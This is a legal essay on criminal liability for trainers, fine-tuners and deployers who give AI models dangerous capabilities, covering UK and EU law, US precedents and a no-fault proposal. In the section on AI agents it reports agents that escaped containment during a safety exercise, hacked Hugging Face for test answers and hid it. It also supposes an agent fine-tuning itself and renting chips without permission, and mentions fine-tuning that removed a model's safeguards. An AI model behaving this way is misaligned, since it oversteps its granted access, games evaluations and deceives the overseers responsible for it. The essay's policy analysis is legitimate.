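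Kidron's larger complaint was that general-purpose models cause much of the harm. She had in mind the chatbot Grok, which users had recently prompted to produce sexual images of real people, including children. Her amendment would have required every provider of an online service, including large language models, to assess whether people could use the service to make abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on how to reduce it. The maximum penalty would have been £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Lord Hanson replied that this would duplicate existing regulation, and offered a power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots. The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

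Both sides had a point. A crime that requires purpose is of little use against a company that carelessly builds a general product, but five years in prison would be a strange penalty for failing to predict what users will type. Kidron's amendment relied on financial penalties, perhaps for that reason, and left the prison sentence for people like B.

### Section 99 and the reasonable person

Section 99 deals with "nudification tools", which produce fake intimate images of real people. It uses the same wide definition of "thing" but judges purpose differently:

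| | Section 72 | Section 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Child sexual abuse images | Fake intimate images of a person |
| Acts | Make, adapt, possess, supply, offer to supply | Make, adapt, supply, offer to supply |
| Test of purpose | Not defined | Whether a reasonable person would think the thing was for that use |
| Main defence | No knowledge or cause to suspect (possession and supply only) | Took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
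| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), describes the section 99 offences as strict liability offences, meaning that the prosecution doesn't have to prove a guilty state of mind. It must prove that B adapted the tool, and that a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would consider that B had adapted it for making intimate images. B can then avoid liability by proving that it took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool on someone who hadn't consented. The government argues that this burden is fair because B knows what precautions it took.

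The definition doesn't mention consent, so it includes a tool that B built for adults who want fake nude pictures of themselves. B would have to rely on the defence. A company that runs its own service can manage this, since it can check who is in the picture and block suspicious requests. It is much harder for someone who publishes weights, because users can remove his precautions.

The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives the police guidance on the offence. No charges under section 99 appear to have been reported yet, so it is unclear how a court would treat a general image model with weak filters.

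### Abilities with many lawful uses

Section 72 works well because, unusually, almost nobody outside testing and law enforcement has a good reason to build a generator of child abuse images. Once the prosecution proves that purpose, it has proved most of what makes the conduct wrong.

Suppose instead that X is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Security companies do this every day with the permission of the systems' owners, so a law against adapting a model "for use for breaking into computers" would cover most of them. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 deals with a similar problem by requiring a criminal purpose. A person commits an offence by making or adapting an article, including a program, *intending* it to be used for certain computer crimes. This offence could already apply to B if B fine-tuned a model for criminal hackers, but not if B wanted to sell it to the hackers'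 victims.

Requiring criminal intent defeats much of the purpose of a capability-defined offence. Supporters of the offence worry about what a dangerous system could do in anyone's hands, whatever its maker intended. With an intent requirement, a well-meaning B could publish the best hacking model in the world without committing a crime.

Section 99 may be a better template for a hacking offence. Breaking into a computer is lawful with the owner's permission, much as making an intimate image is lawful with the subject's consent. A statute could therefore forbid B to adapt a model for hacking unless B took all reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised use. Those steps might include verifying customers, logging their sessions and keeping the weights private. The prosecution wouldn't need to show that B wanted anyone to commit a crime.

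Neither approach transfers easily to superintelligence. Developers who want to build it say they are trying to cure diseases or make discoveries, and most probably mean it. If the law applies only to people whose purpose is to disempower humanity, hardly anyone will break it. If it applies to anyone whose purpose is to build something very capable, it becomes a ban on capability again, and the prosecution must again prove what the model can do.

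### What B has to know

If a statute simply forbids anyone to "modify a model so that it has X", the main issue is B's state of mind. Suppose the official test includes a good scaffold and long reasoning, so that B's fine-tuning raised the score of A's model from 25% to 70% and gave it X.

The leading American case on whether a defendant must know what makes an object illegal is *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples owned a rifle designed to fire one shot for each pull of the trigger. Somebody had filed down a metal part and installed pieces of a military rifle, which made it an unregistered machine gun. Staples said it had never fired automatically while he had it. He faced up to ten years in prison. The trial judge told the jury that it didn't matter whether he knew what the gun could do, but the Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew about the features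 that made the rifle a machine gun.

The statute didn't mention knowledge, but the Court was reluctant to assume that Congress wanted to imprison people for an innocent mistake. Americans have long owned guns lawfully, so a gun owner has no particular reason to think he may be committing a crime. But nobody who has a hand grenade can be surprised that the law regulates it. A language model seems closer to the rifle. Tens of thousands of people fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary reasons, so a court would probably require B to know that its model had X unless the legislature clearly said otherwise. B wouldn't need to know that having X was illegal.

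However, a gun either keeps firing or it doesn't, whereas X is a score of at least 50% in a particular set-up. B might test its model with a weaker scaffold, get 45%, and honestly believe that the model fell short. It would be sensible to require B to know that the model could do the task about as reliably as the statute specifies. A jury could infer this knowledge from B's test results and messages, but a defendant with mediocre test results would have a real defence.

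The answer also depends on what B was trying to do:

| Version of B | If the crime requires knowledge | If recklessness is enough | If negligence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought X | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Suspected X | Guilty only if it suspected so strongly that it was wilfully blind | Guilty if it had no good reason to take the risk | Probably guilty |
| Had a harmless aim and no suspicion | Not guilty | Not guilty | Depends on what a competent modifier would have noticed |

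*B sought the ability.* This is the easiest case to prove, and B's choice of data may supply most of the evidence. B can't avoid liability by skipping the final test, since the Model Penal Code treats acting with the purpose of producing a result as at least as bad as knowing that it will follow. B might be guilty even if it failed. Suppose the official test gives models no tools, so B's version scores only 20%. B hasn't committed the full offence, but it has tried to, and the law of attempt generally covers someone who takes substantial steps toward a crime they intend to commit.

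*B suspected it.* Suppose B wants to sell a tool for testing network security. Partway through training, the score for X has risen from 25% to 45%, and an engineer warns that another week will probably take it past 50%. If B cancels the remaining tests so that nobody will know, it has probably been wilfully blind, which counts as knowledge. If B continues training because it is busy and doesn't think much about the warning, it is better described as reckless.

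B is easier to convict of recklessness than A. A had to guess what thousands of strangers might do with its model, while B only had to consider its own data and scores, and B could have stopped. But B might have a good reason to take the risk. A hospital's security contractor that trains a hacking model in a sealed laboratory, with no plan to release it, has a better justification than a company that puts the weights online.

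English law has a lower standard between suspicion and negligence. In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), the parents of a young man who had gone to Syria were charged with sending him money when they had "reasonable cause to suspect" that it might be used for terrorism. The UK Supreme Court held that the prosecution didn't have to prove they actually suspected this, because it was enough that the information they had would have made a reasonable person suspicious. Section 72 uses similar words in its defence for suppliers, so a platform that ignores an obviously suspicious model description could be liable even if nobody there thought about it.

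*B produced the ability by accident.* Suppose B trains a model to repair faulty software, and the model also becomes good at exploiting the faults. Such accidents are quite plausible. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened models' safety training. Under a rule like the one in *Staples*, B is innocent when it finishes training.

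B can't stay innocent for long after somebody shows it the test result. If possession is also a crime, B now knowingly possesses a model with X. Staples would similarly have lost his defence the first time his rifle fired automatically. A fair statute would give B some time to react. It could adapt the defence in section 72 for people who receive a generator they didn't ask for. B would then have a defence if it reported or deleted the weights within a reasonable time, but not if it kept selling access while taking legal advice.

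### A chain of small modifications

Nine companies could take B's place, each downloading the previous company's model, fine-tuning it and publishing the result. A's model starts at 5% on the official test, and each company adds 5 points. The eighth company's version scores 45%, and the ninth's reaches 50%, so the ninth version has X.

A law against modifying a model "so that it has X" is most naturally read as making only the ninth company guilty, because the other eight each produced a lawful model. This seems arbitrary, since the ninth did no more than the others, but criminal law often has this effect. If a lorry may carry ten tonnes, the person who knowingly adds the crate that takes it over the limit overloads it, even though the earlier crates were just as heavy.

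The ninth company may also have a defence that the lorry comparison leaves out. A lorry's weight is easy to measure, but the company may not know that the model it started from scored 45%. If it was training for something else and nobody had published the score, it lacked the knowledge that *Staples* would require. In that case nobody is guilty, even though the nine companies together have built what the statute forbids.

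Causation doesn't solve this. If the gains are additive, the ninth version would have scored only 45% if any one company had not added its 5 points, so all nine companies are but-for causes, and so is A. But if the later companies knew what they were doing, their free and informed decisions would probably break the causal link to the earlier companies, as in *Kennedy*. If the later companies didn't know, the earlier ones almost certainly didn't either.

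The but-for test gives an even stranger result if a tenth company raises the score to 55%. Removing any single company's work would then leave a model that still passes, so no company's contribution was necessary for X in the tenth version. The prosecution would do better to charge the ninth company for the ninth version, where the capability first appeared.

The earlier companies can be guilty of conspiracy if they agreed to produce X. They don't need a written contract, or even to have met. In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of salesmen who had joined a scheme to sell whisky above the legal price. They didn't know everyone involved, but each knew that he was part of a larger plan. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), by contrast, several groups had used the same broker to obtain fraudulent loans. Most had no connection with each other, and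 the Court refused to treat them as members of one conspiracy.

The nine companies could resemble either group. If they all belong to a forum that exists to push an open-weight model past the test for X, and each posts its score for the next to improve on, the case looks like *Blumenthal*. The first company could then be guilty of conspiracy even though its own model scored only 10%. If each company instead wanted a better programming assistant and happened to start from the most popular download, there is no conspiracy, because sharing a starting model, like sharing a broker, does not amount to an agreement.

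A legislature could instead write a rule that adds up work done in separate rounds. In many American states, a prosecutor may combine the amounts a thief took in a single scheme, so the thief can't avoid a serious charge by stealing a little at a time. The same rule would make sense for a company that splits its fine-tuning into nine rounds, or gives the rounds to nine subsidiaries. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that a company barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on that data.

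It would be unfair to extend this to strangers without some limit, because the first company would become guilty through eight later decisions that it couldn't control and may never have heard about. A defensible rule would count other people's work against a company only if it knew about that work and meant to build on it or contribute to the final result. This is close to conspiracy without the agreement. It would cover a forum participant who never communicated with the others, but not a programmer who contributed unknowingly.

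A reporting duty would be more useful against a chain of people with innocent motives. Suppose anyone who knowingly raised a model's score for X above 30% had to tell the regulator and publish a warning with the weights. The sixth company would be the first to exceed that level. The seventh, eighth and ninth would then have been warned, and whoever crossed 50% would find it hard to plead ignorance. The regulator could also intervene three companies before anyone committed the main offence.

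### Too many to regulate?

It is unclear how many people any such duty would cover. Williams and colleagues say that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of others. Customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits some modification, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. These include hobbyists, universities, start-ups and multinational companies. The figures are old, and the current numbers are presumably much higher.

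There is a good case for leaving most modifiers alone. They often have little money for lawyers or specialised tests, and a rule that merely annoys a large company could drive a small one out of business. Many can't see enough of the original model to understand the effects of their changes. A regulator with 900,000 models to supervise would probably enforce the rules badly, so the rules would burden honest modifiers while dangerous ones ignored them. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified examples of modified models causing harm, though this may be because harm is hard to trace to a particular change.

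The Home Office now has better evidence for one kind of harm. Its factsheet describes a web page with links to models that offenders had optimised to reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. But those modifiers knew what they were doing, so the example is a stronger argument for an offence like the one in section 72 than for requiring everyone who fine-tunes a model to register.

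The argument for imposing duties on B is that rules for A can't control what B does. If A trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and B removes the refusals, a regulator with power only over A can do nothing about B's version. Ordering A to restrict modifications wouldn't help once the weights are public, and it might not be enough even for a closed model. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers, without making their purpose obvious, used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions.

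They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and legal duties for original trainers, and adding duties for modifiers only if those measures prove inadequate. The modifier duties they sketch are fairly narrow. These would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly weakened its safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original trainer or a large improvement at tasks used in dangerous fields. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective precautions.

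This would exclude most of the 900,000, but the first condition would usually exclude B too, because A's model is below most of the compute thresholds. Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model could become dangerous after enough enhancement, but their test doesn't cover that case. They wanted modifiers' duties to support an existing system of regulation, not to enlarge it. For a law about modest models, I would drop the first condition and keep the others.

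The number of modifiers is also a weaker objection to creating a crime than to requiring licences. The state can punish burglary without registering everyone who owns a crowbar. If an offence requires B to seek X, or to know that its model has X, almost everyone who fine-tunes a model can ignore it. Prosecutors still have to find the few people it covers, which may be difficult when those people publish anonymously. A duty to test and report is more burdensome, so it should apply only to people who train on listed dangerous subjects or who start from a model with a high published score. Fines would be enough for most breaches of this duty.

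### Is fine-tuning just another way to use a model?

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, distinguishes fine-tuners from users. On this account, a user only invokes abilities that a model already has, while a fine-tuner changes how the model behaves, what risks it creates and where it is suitable. Zhang calls this "capability reconfiguration" and thinks the fine-tuner should be responsible for it, because the fine-tuner controls the change. B might argue that it is simply a user who adjusted a flexible product that A sold or gave away, as a customer adjusts a car seat. Zhang rejects this view and argues that existing law also wrongly treats fine-tuners as users.

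Under the proposal, liability would be based on control over the capability. The fine-tuner would owe a duty of care throughout the process, be separately responsible for its data, and answer for increases in capability that were objectively foreseeable. It would also have to disclose risks and keep records. Zhang is particularly concerned about "capability spillover" and about responsibility being divided until nobody has enough of it. The second concern fairly describes the situation of the nine companies.

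Much of this fits B well. B chose the examples, ran the training and decided when to stop, which neither A nor C could have done for it. The record-keeping duty would preserve the checkpoints and test results that investigators need. Zhang sees the European Union's rules on substantial modification as a step in this direction, although the one-third compute threshold would exclude B.

I am less sure about the sharp division between using a model and reconfiguring it. B may only have drawn out an ability that A supplied, and C may add more to the score than B did without changing any weights. *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks changes from simple prompting up to distillation, and argues that the modifier's share of responsibility should grow with the extent of the change and the harm it could cause. It regards every output as the joint product of the original developer and whoever customised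 the model. This view seems to fit the technical evidence better, though even a small change, such as B's 0.25%, can be the dangerous one.

Zhang's foreseeability standard also needs care in a criminal statute, because it would make B liable for what a reasonable fine-tuner would have predicted, whether or not B predicted it. That is essentially negligence. It may be a fair standard when deciding who pays for the damage, since B earned money from the model and could have bought insurance. It is much harder to justify prison for the company that was trying to repair faulty software.

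## Liability of the deployer

C wrote some software and paid for many tokens. By the Shapley calculation, that accounted for 56% of the gain in the eight tests, more than B's fine-tuning. But if the statute forbids only training a model with X, C has the simple defence that it never trained anything.

### Is scaffolding or inference "training"?

The defence is probably sound, because AI engineers use "train" to mean adjusting a model's weights, and C did not change the weights. A prosecutor might reply that "train" has a broader meaning in ordinary English. An employer trains a new clerk by giving him a manual, some tools and notes on past mistakes, and a scaffold gives a model much the same things.

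American courts are unlikely to read the word that broadly, because the rule of lenity gives defendants the benefit of a real ambiguity. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man was sentenced to three years in prison under a law about stolen motor vehicles for moving a stolen aeroplane between states. The law covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", which arguably includes an aeroplane. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because most people would take those words to mean something that travels on land.

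Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom and 45 other countries, forbids punishing someone for an act that wasn't a crime when he did it. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) that Article 7 also stops courts from extending a criminal law by analogy. Judges can still develop the law gradually if people could reasonably foresee the result. But C could hardly foresee that buying tokens would count as training, because the industry contrasts training with inference.

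The defence fails if C uses test-time training, which fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the problem at hand. C would then be training in the strict sense, even though C discards the altered weights afterwards.

A law against training AI can miss companies that change a model's behaviour through instructions alone, as a Tennessee bill shows. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* describes a December 2025 proposal to make it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to "provide emotional support". A company can often get this behaviour from an ordinary model by adding a line of instructions before the user's message. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) defined AI as a "machine-based system", which could include the instructions, but a prosecutor would still have had to show that writing them was training.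 The legislature dropped the felony. The version that became law in May only orders a study of AI, according to FastDemocracy's *SB1493* (2026).

### Develop, make, adapt and deploy

"Develop" is broader, because programmers routinely say they develop software. If the law covers AI "systems", C developed one when it built the scaffold around B's version, but if the law covers only "models", C probably didn't develop one. It is hard to describe raising a token limit as developing either.

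English courts have read "make" broadly. In *R v Bowden* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a man who downloaded indecent images of children had "made" them, because making includes causing something to exist. On that approach, C made a system with X when it combined the parts. American gun law defines "make" to include "putting together", and a drafter who wanted to cover C could copy that phrase.

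"Adapt" requires a change to something that already exists. C's scaffold doesn't change B's model, but writing new tools for an existing agent plainly adapts the agent. If C instead buys a finished agent and only raises its token limit, a court might find that C adapted it or merely used a control the maker supplied. Strict construction favours the second reading.

The word "deploy" covers C most directly. Sanders and Casar's early summary would have forbidden anyone to "develop or deploy" superintelligent AI, so a company could break the law without developing anything. The "or" also affects developers. LexBlog reports that Senator Bo Watson worried that "develops or deploys" in a Tennessee bill on AI and mental health care would apply to developers independently. But "deploy" can suggest releasing a product to others, and a company that runs an agent only for itself might deny having deployed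 it. "Operate", which Sobel's bill includes, covers such a company more clearly.

| Verb | C writes a scaffold | C only raises the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train | No | No, unless the weights change at run time |
| Develop | Probably, if the law covers "systems" | Probably not |
| Make | Probably | Arguable |
| Adapt | Probably | Arguable |
| Deploy or operate | Only if C also runs the system | Yes |

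### A capability that depends on the token limit

With the scaffold and B's fine-tuning, C's system scored 40% on a short token allowance and 70% on a million tokens. Suppose the short allowance was 4,000 tokens and each doubling added the same number of points. The million-token limit is 250 times as large, and the system needs a third of the 30-point gain to reach the statute's 50%:

4,000 × 250^(1/3) ≈ 25,200 tokens

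C would be innocent with a limit of 20,000 tokens and guilty with a limit of 30,000. The weights and software are the same in both cases, and the extra tokens cost a few cents at most.

It's also unclear whether the system has X when nobody is running it. A statute could define X by the system's current settings, so that the system has X whenever the limit is above about 25,000 tokens, even when idle. C could then keep the limit at 20,000 until the day it needed X. The statute could instead include any settings that C could easily choose. That would close the loophole, but it might also cover nearly everyone who has downloaded B's version, since anyone can add a public scaffold and raise a limit.

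The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992). The company sold a pistol with a kit of parts that could convert it into either a lawful long-barrelled rifle or a short-barrelled one, which the law taxed and regulated. The government argued that the company had already made a short-barrelled rifle by packaging the parts together. The Court rejected this argument, and the main opinion relied on the rule of lenity. C's components also have many lawful uses.

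The English case *R v Porter* (2006) suggests a limit on possession. Police recovered indecent images that a man had deleted from his computer. The Court of Appeal held that he no longer possessed images he couldn't retrieve, and that the jury should consider his skills and software when deciding whether he could. By analogy, C would possess a system with X only if C could run it at the necessary budget. A student who had the same files but no money for tokens might not possess it.

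An operating offence avoids most of these problems. It would forbid running a system at settings that meet the official test, and C's logs would record the settings it used. The police couldn't act until C switched the system on, but C couldn't be guilty merely because of what it might have done with its files.

### What C has to know

If courts followed *Staples*, C's required knowledge would depend on which verb the statute used:

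| Offence | When C commits it | What C must know |
|---|---|---|
| Making | When it assembles a system that passes | How reliably the system can do the task |
| Possessing | While it controls such a system, running or not | The same, and that it still has the system |
| Operating | While it runs the system at settings that pass | How reliably the system can do the task at those settings |
| Using | When it gives the system the forbidden task | What the task is |

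C can find out more easily than A or B because it has the complete system and can test it at the settings it plans to use. But testing at a million tokens per task costs more than testing at 4,000, so a company might run only the cheaper test, see a result of 40%, and honestly believe that its product was lawful. A company that skipped the expensive test because it expected a bad result would have a much weaker defence.

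C's knowledge can also go out of date. If C reaches the model through B's online service, B may replace it with a better one that gives C's system X, even though C has changed nothing. If the offence requires knowledge, C is innocent until it finds out, but it should then have to lower the budget or switch the system off promptly.

An offence of using a forbidden capability needs the least technical evidence. A deployer who runs a system with that capability for bookkeeping does not use the capability. If the deployer tells the system to break into a bank, ordinary computer-crime law probably covers that already, so the new offence would add little.

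### Framework authors, operators, users and cloud providers

One company does everything in C's part of the scenario. In practice, four parties may share the work.

An agent framework is general software that anyone can connect to a model. It can't do any task without a model, so it doesn't have X by any test. Its publisher may not know which models people use with it, and is in much the same position as A. A publisher who wrote tools and instructions specifically for X would be closer to the maker of an abuse-image generator under section 72.

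The company that runs the agent is the natural target for an operating offence because it chooses the model, connects it to the framework, sets the maximum budget and keeps the logs. If it sells a product that lets customers choose any budget up to a million tokens, it should test the product at a million.

A user who chooses the compute budget usually can't see the system's test scores, so it would be harsh to convict him of operating a system with X because he moved a slider from "normal" to "maximum". He deserves more blame if he deliberately evades the operator's limit, for example by feeding the notes from one run into the next until the task is finished.

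The cloud provider rents out the chips and sees the customer's bills and electricity use, but not necessarily the tasks. It offers the same service to everyone, as FedEx did. It shouldn't count as the operator merely because the weights are on its machines. But if it runs the agents itself as a managed service, it is doing the operator's job and should have the operator's duties.

### The EU's ban on sexual image systems

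A new European Union law divides responsibility in roughly this way. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the AI Act a ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who hasn't consented. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). According to Mayer Brown, it covers supplying a system to produce such material, supplying one without reasonable safety measures, and using one to produce such material.

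The rule on safety measures is the most interesting for a capability-defined offence. A supplier without reasonable and adequate safeguards breaches it if a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the forbidden images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification. "Architecture" and "functionalities" could describe a scaffold, so a supplier could be liable even if it never changed the weights. "Reproducible" should exclude a single lucky result in hundreds of attempts.

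C might count as a supplier as well as a user. The AI Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it, and its rules on suppliers also cover a company that puts a system into service for its own use. If C built an image generator around B's model, C could be responsible for the generator's safeguards even if it had no customers.

The rule for users is narrower and depends on purpose. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which give the legislature's reasons, say that the rule doesn't cover accidental generation or lawful use of a system that lacks proper safeguards. It does cover someone who gets around a lawful system's safeguards to make forbidden images. The ban also leaves suppliers free to develop the technical ability to generate images.

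In April, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued that open-source suppliers who take reasonable precautions shouldn't be liable when other people misuse their systems. The final text partly reflects this position. A supplier must correct misuse that it observes or learns about, but under the recitals, what is reasonable depends partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open source. The duty presumably has to be lighter for a supplier that can't recall published weights.

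The ban is regulatory rather than criminal. *Chapter XII* of the European Union's AI Act sets fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. According to the recitals, member states may impose penalties "of a criminal nature" but should not punish someone twice for the same conduct. The Act also exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI for purely personal purposes (Osborne Clarke, 2026). If a man makes fake nude pictures of his neighbour at home, his liability therefore probably depends on national criminal law.

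It's too early to judge how well the ban works. A day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the existing official guidelines on prohibited AI practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new bans. So "significant technical modification" is still largely undefined, and it's unclear whether a $2,100 fine-tuning run would qualify.

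A hacking offence modelled on section 99 could include that section's separate rule for users, so that C's customers would be liable only for trying to break in. As a criminal provision, it would need a more exact definition of "reasonable and adequate", and a mental element if it carried a prison sentence.

### How a company is convicted

A, B and C are companies, so courts have to decide which people's conduct and knowledge count as each company's.

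Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), American federal law has allowed a company to be convicted of a crime that any employee commits within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company can be guilty even if the employee broke its rules. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a hotel company whose purchasing agent had threatened a supplier against instructions. So if a junior engineer at C knowingly runs the system at a million tokens to impress a client, C may be guilty even if its policy sets a limit of 20,000.

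Knowledge may be spread across the company. A tester may know the model's test score, an engineer may know about the scaffold, and a finance manager may approve the token bill without knowing what it is for. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this when the crime requires intent.

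English law was much narrower. Under the "directing mind and will" doctrine that prevailed in the twentieth century, a company could generally be convicted only if someone at its very top was guilty, according to the law firm CMS's note on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket chain escaped conviction over a misleading price because the branch manager who had failed to check it was too junior to count as the company. A 2023 statute introduced a wider test, but only for listed economic crimes such as fraud.

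Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended that test to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. A company now commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within his actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. The company isn't liable under this section for conduct entirely outside the United Kingdom if it couldn't have committed the offence there itself.

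C's head of engineering would probably qualify as a senior manager, but the junior engineer wouldn't. If the head of engineering knowingly approves the million-token limit, C is guilty too, even if it has a good compliance programme. *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) notes that the Act gives companies no defence of having reasonable procedures. But the senior manager must have committed the whole offence himself, so if the tester never told him the score, the prosecution has no offence to attribute to C under section 250.

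### When an AI agent makes the enhancement

Suppose C tells its agent to get better at bookkeeping and gives it a cloud account with a credit limit. The agent writes new tools, rents chips and fine-tunes B's model on its own best attempts. The new version has X. This is training in the ordinary technical sense, but no person decided to do it, and perhaps nobody at C knows it happened.

Agents have already done serious things their operators didn't ask for. Axios reported that during a safety exercise in 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing.

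C's agent can't be guilty under existing law because it isn't a legal person. It also can't be a senior manager under section 250, because a senior manager has to be an individual. The prosecution needs a human or corporate defendant and a reason to blame that defendant.

If somebody at C wanted X, the doctrine of innocent agency is a good analogy. A person who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had committed it himself. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder even though her plan had gone wrong. A court could reach the same result for an AI agent by treating it as a tool rather than an innocent person. If C told the agent to do whatever it took to pass the test for X, it shouldn't matter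 that the agent chose fine-tuning. But this reasoning requires a guilty mind, which a company that wanted better bookkeeping didn't have.

Recklessness covers a company that ignored warnings. Just Security discusses *People v. Knoller*, a Californian case about a woman whose two large dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. The woman knew she wasn't strong enough to hold them, but still walked them through her apartment building without muzzles. The state's highest court held that she could be guilty of murder if she was aware that she was endangering life.

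C would be in a similar position if its logs showed the agent renting chips without permission and C left it running. C would have a better defence if this were the first sign of trouble, though the Hugging Face attack makes it harder for any operator to call such behaviour unimaginable.

A separate offence of failing to supervise could cover a company that never looked at the logs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a food warehouse. He was fined $250 because he had the authority to correct the infestation and hadn't done so, even though he hadn't intended or caused it. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 similarly punishes companies that fail to prevent bribery, unless they prove they had adequate procedures.

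A version for AI might require C to cap the agent's spending, block its access to training services unless a person approves, and set an alarm for new model files. C would be guilty if the agent produced X and C had no such controls. Outside standards would help a jury decide what was adequate. Common Dreams reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced alongside Sanders and Casar's announcement, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely. Fines would suit this offence better than prison, because the fault is carelessness and nobody may have been harmed.

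### No-fault liability

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post prompted by the Hugging Face attack, goes further and proposes that whoever deploys a model be liable for its actions as if they had taken them themselves, under both criminal and civil law. Google would be responsible if it ran the open-weight model Kimi, Anthropic would be responsible if it ran Claude on Google's hardware, and a private individual who ran DeepSeek at home would be responsible for that copy.

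One argument is that the party best able to prevent harm should pay for it regardless of fault, because it would then invest in real safety measures instead of paperwork that makes it look blameless. One commenter adds that no-fault liability, unlike negligence, gives a company no reason to avoid testing.

Other commenters object that this kind of liability belongs in civil law. A farmer pays for the damage when his cattle wander into a neighbour's field, but he isn't guilty of trespass. They argue that it would be just as absurd to treat a dog's owner as though he had bitten the victim. The proposal's answer is that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog. But a critic notes that American authorities rarely prosecute a company for one junior employee's misconduct, so treating AI agents like employees may lead to few convictions.

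Many crimes require intent, which is harder to deal with. The proposal would have courts ask whether the AI had the required intent, perhaps by reading the model's written reasoning, but those logs may be missing or misleading. One critic thinks that an AI has no mental states, in which case no company would ever be liable under the proposal for a crime that requires intent.

An offence defined by capability avoids that problem, because the court only has to decide whether C's system had X. But it is even more unfair to C. If B replaced its hosted model overnight, C would become guilty of a crime without having done anything or harmed anyone. A no-fault rule would at least need to give C time to respond once C could have discovered the change.

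The rule might also be easy to avoid. A commenter expects people to set up a shell company for each deployment, so that a conviction would do them little harm. Convicting one operator of an open-weight model wouldn't stop others from running it. Another commenter suggests compulsory insurance, which would solve part of the shell-company problem. C would have to buy cover before running a powerful agent, and the insurer would have its own reasons to ask about the token limit.
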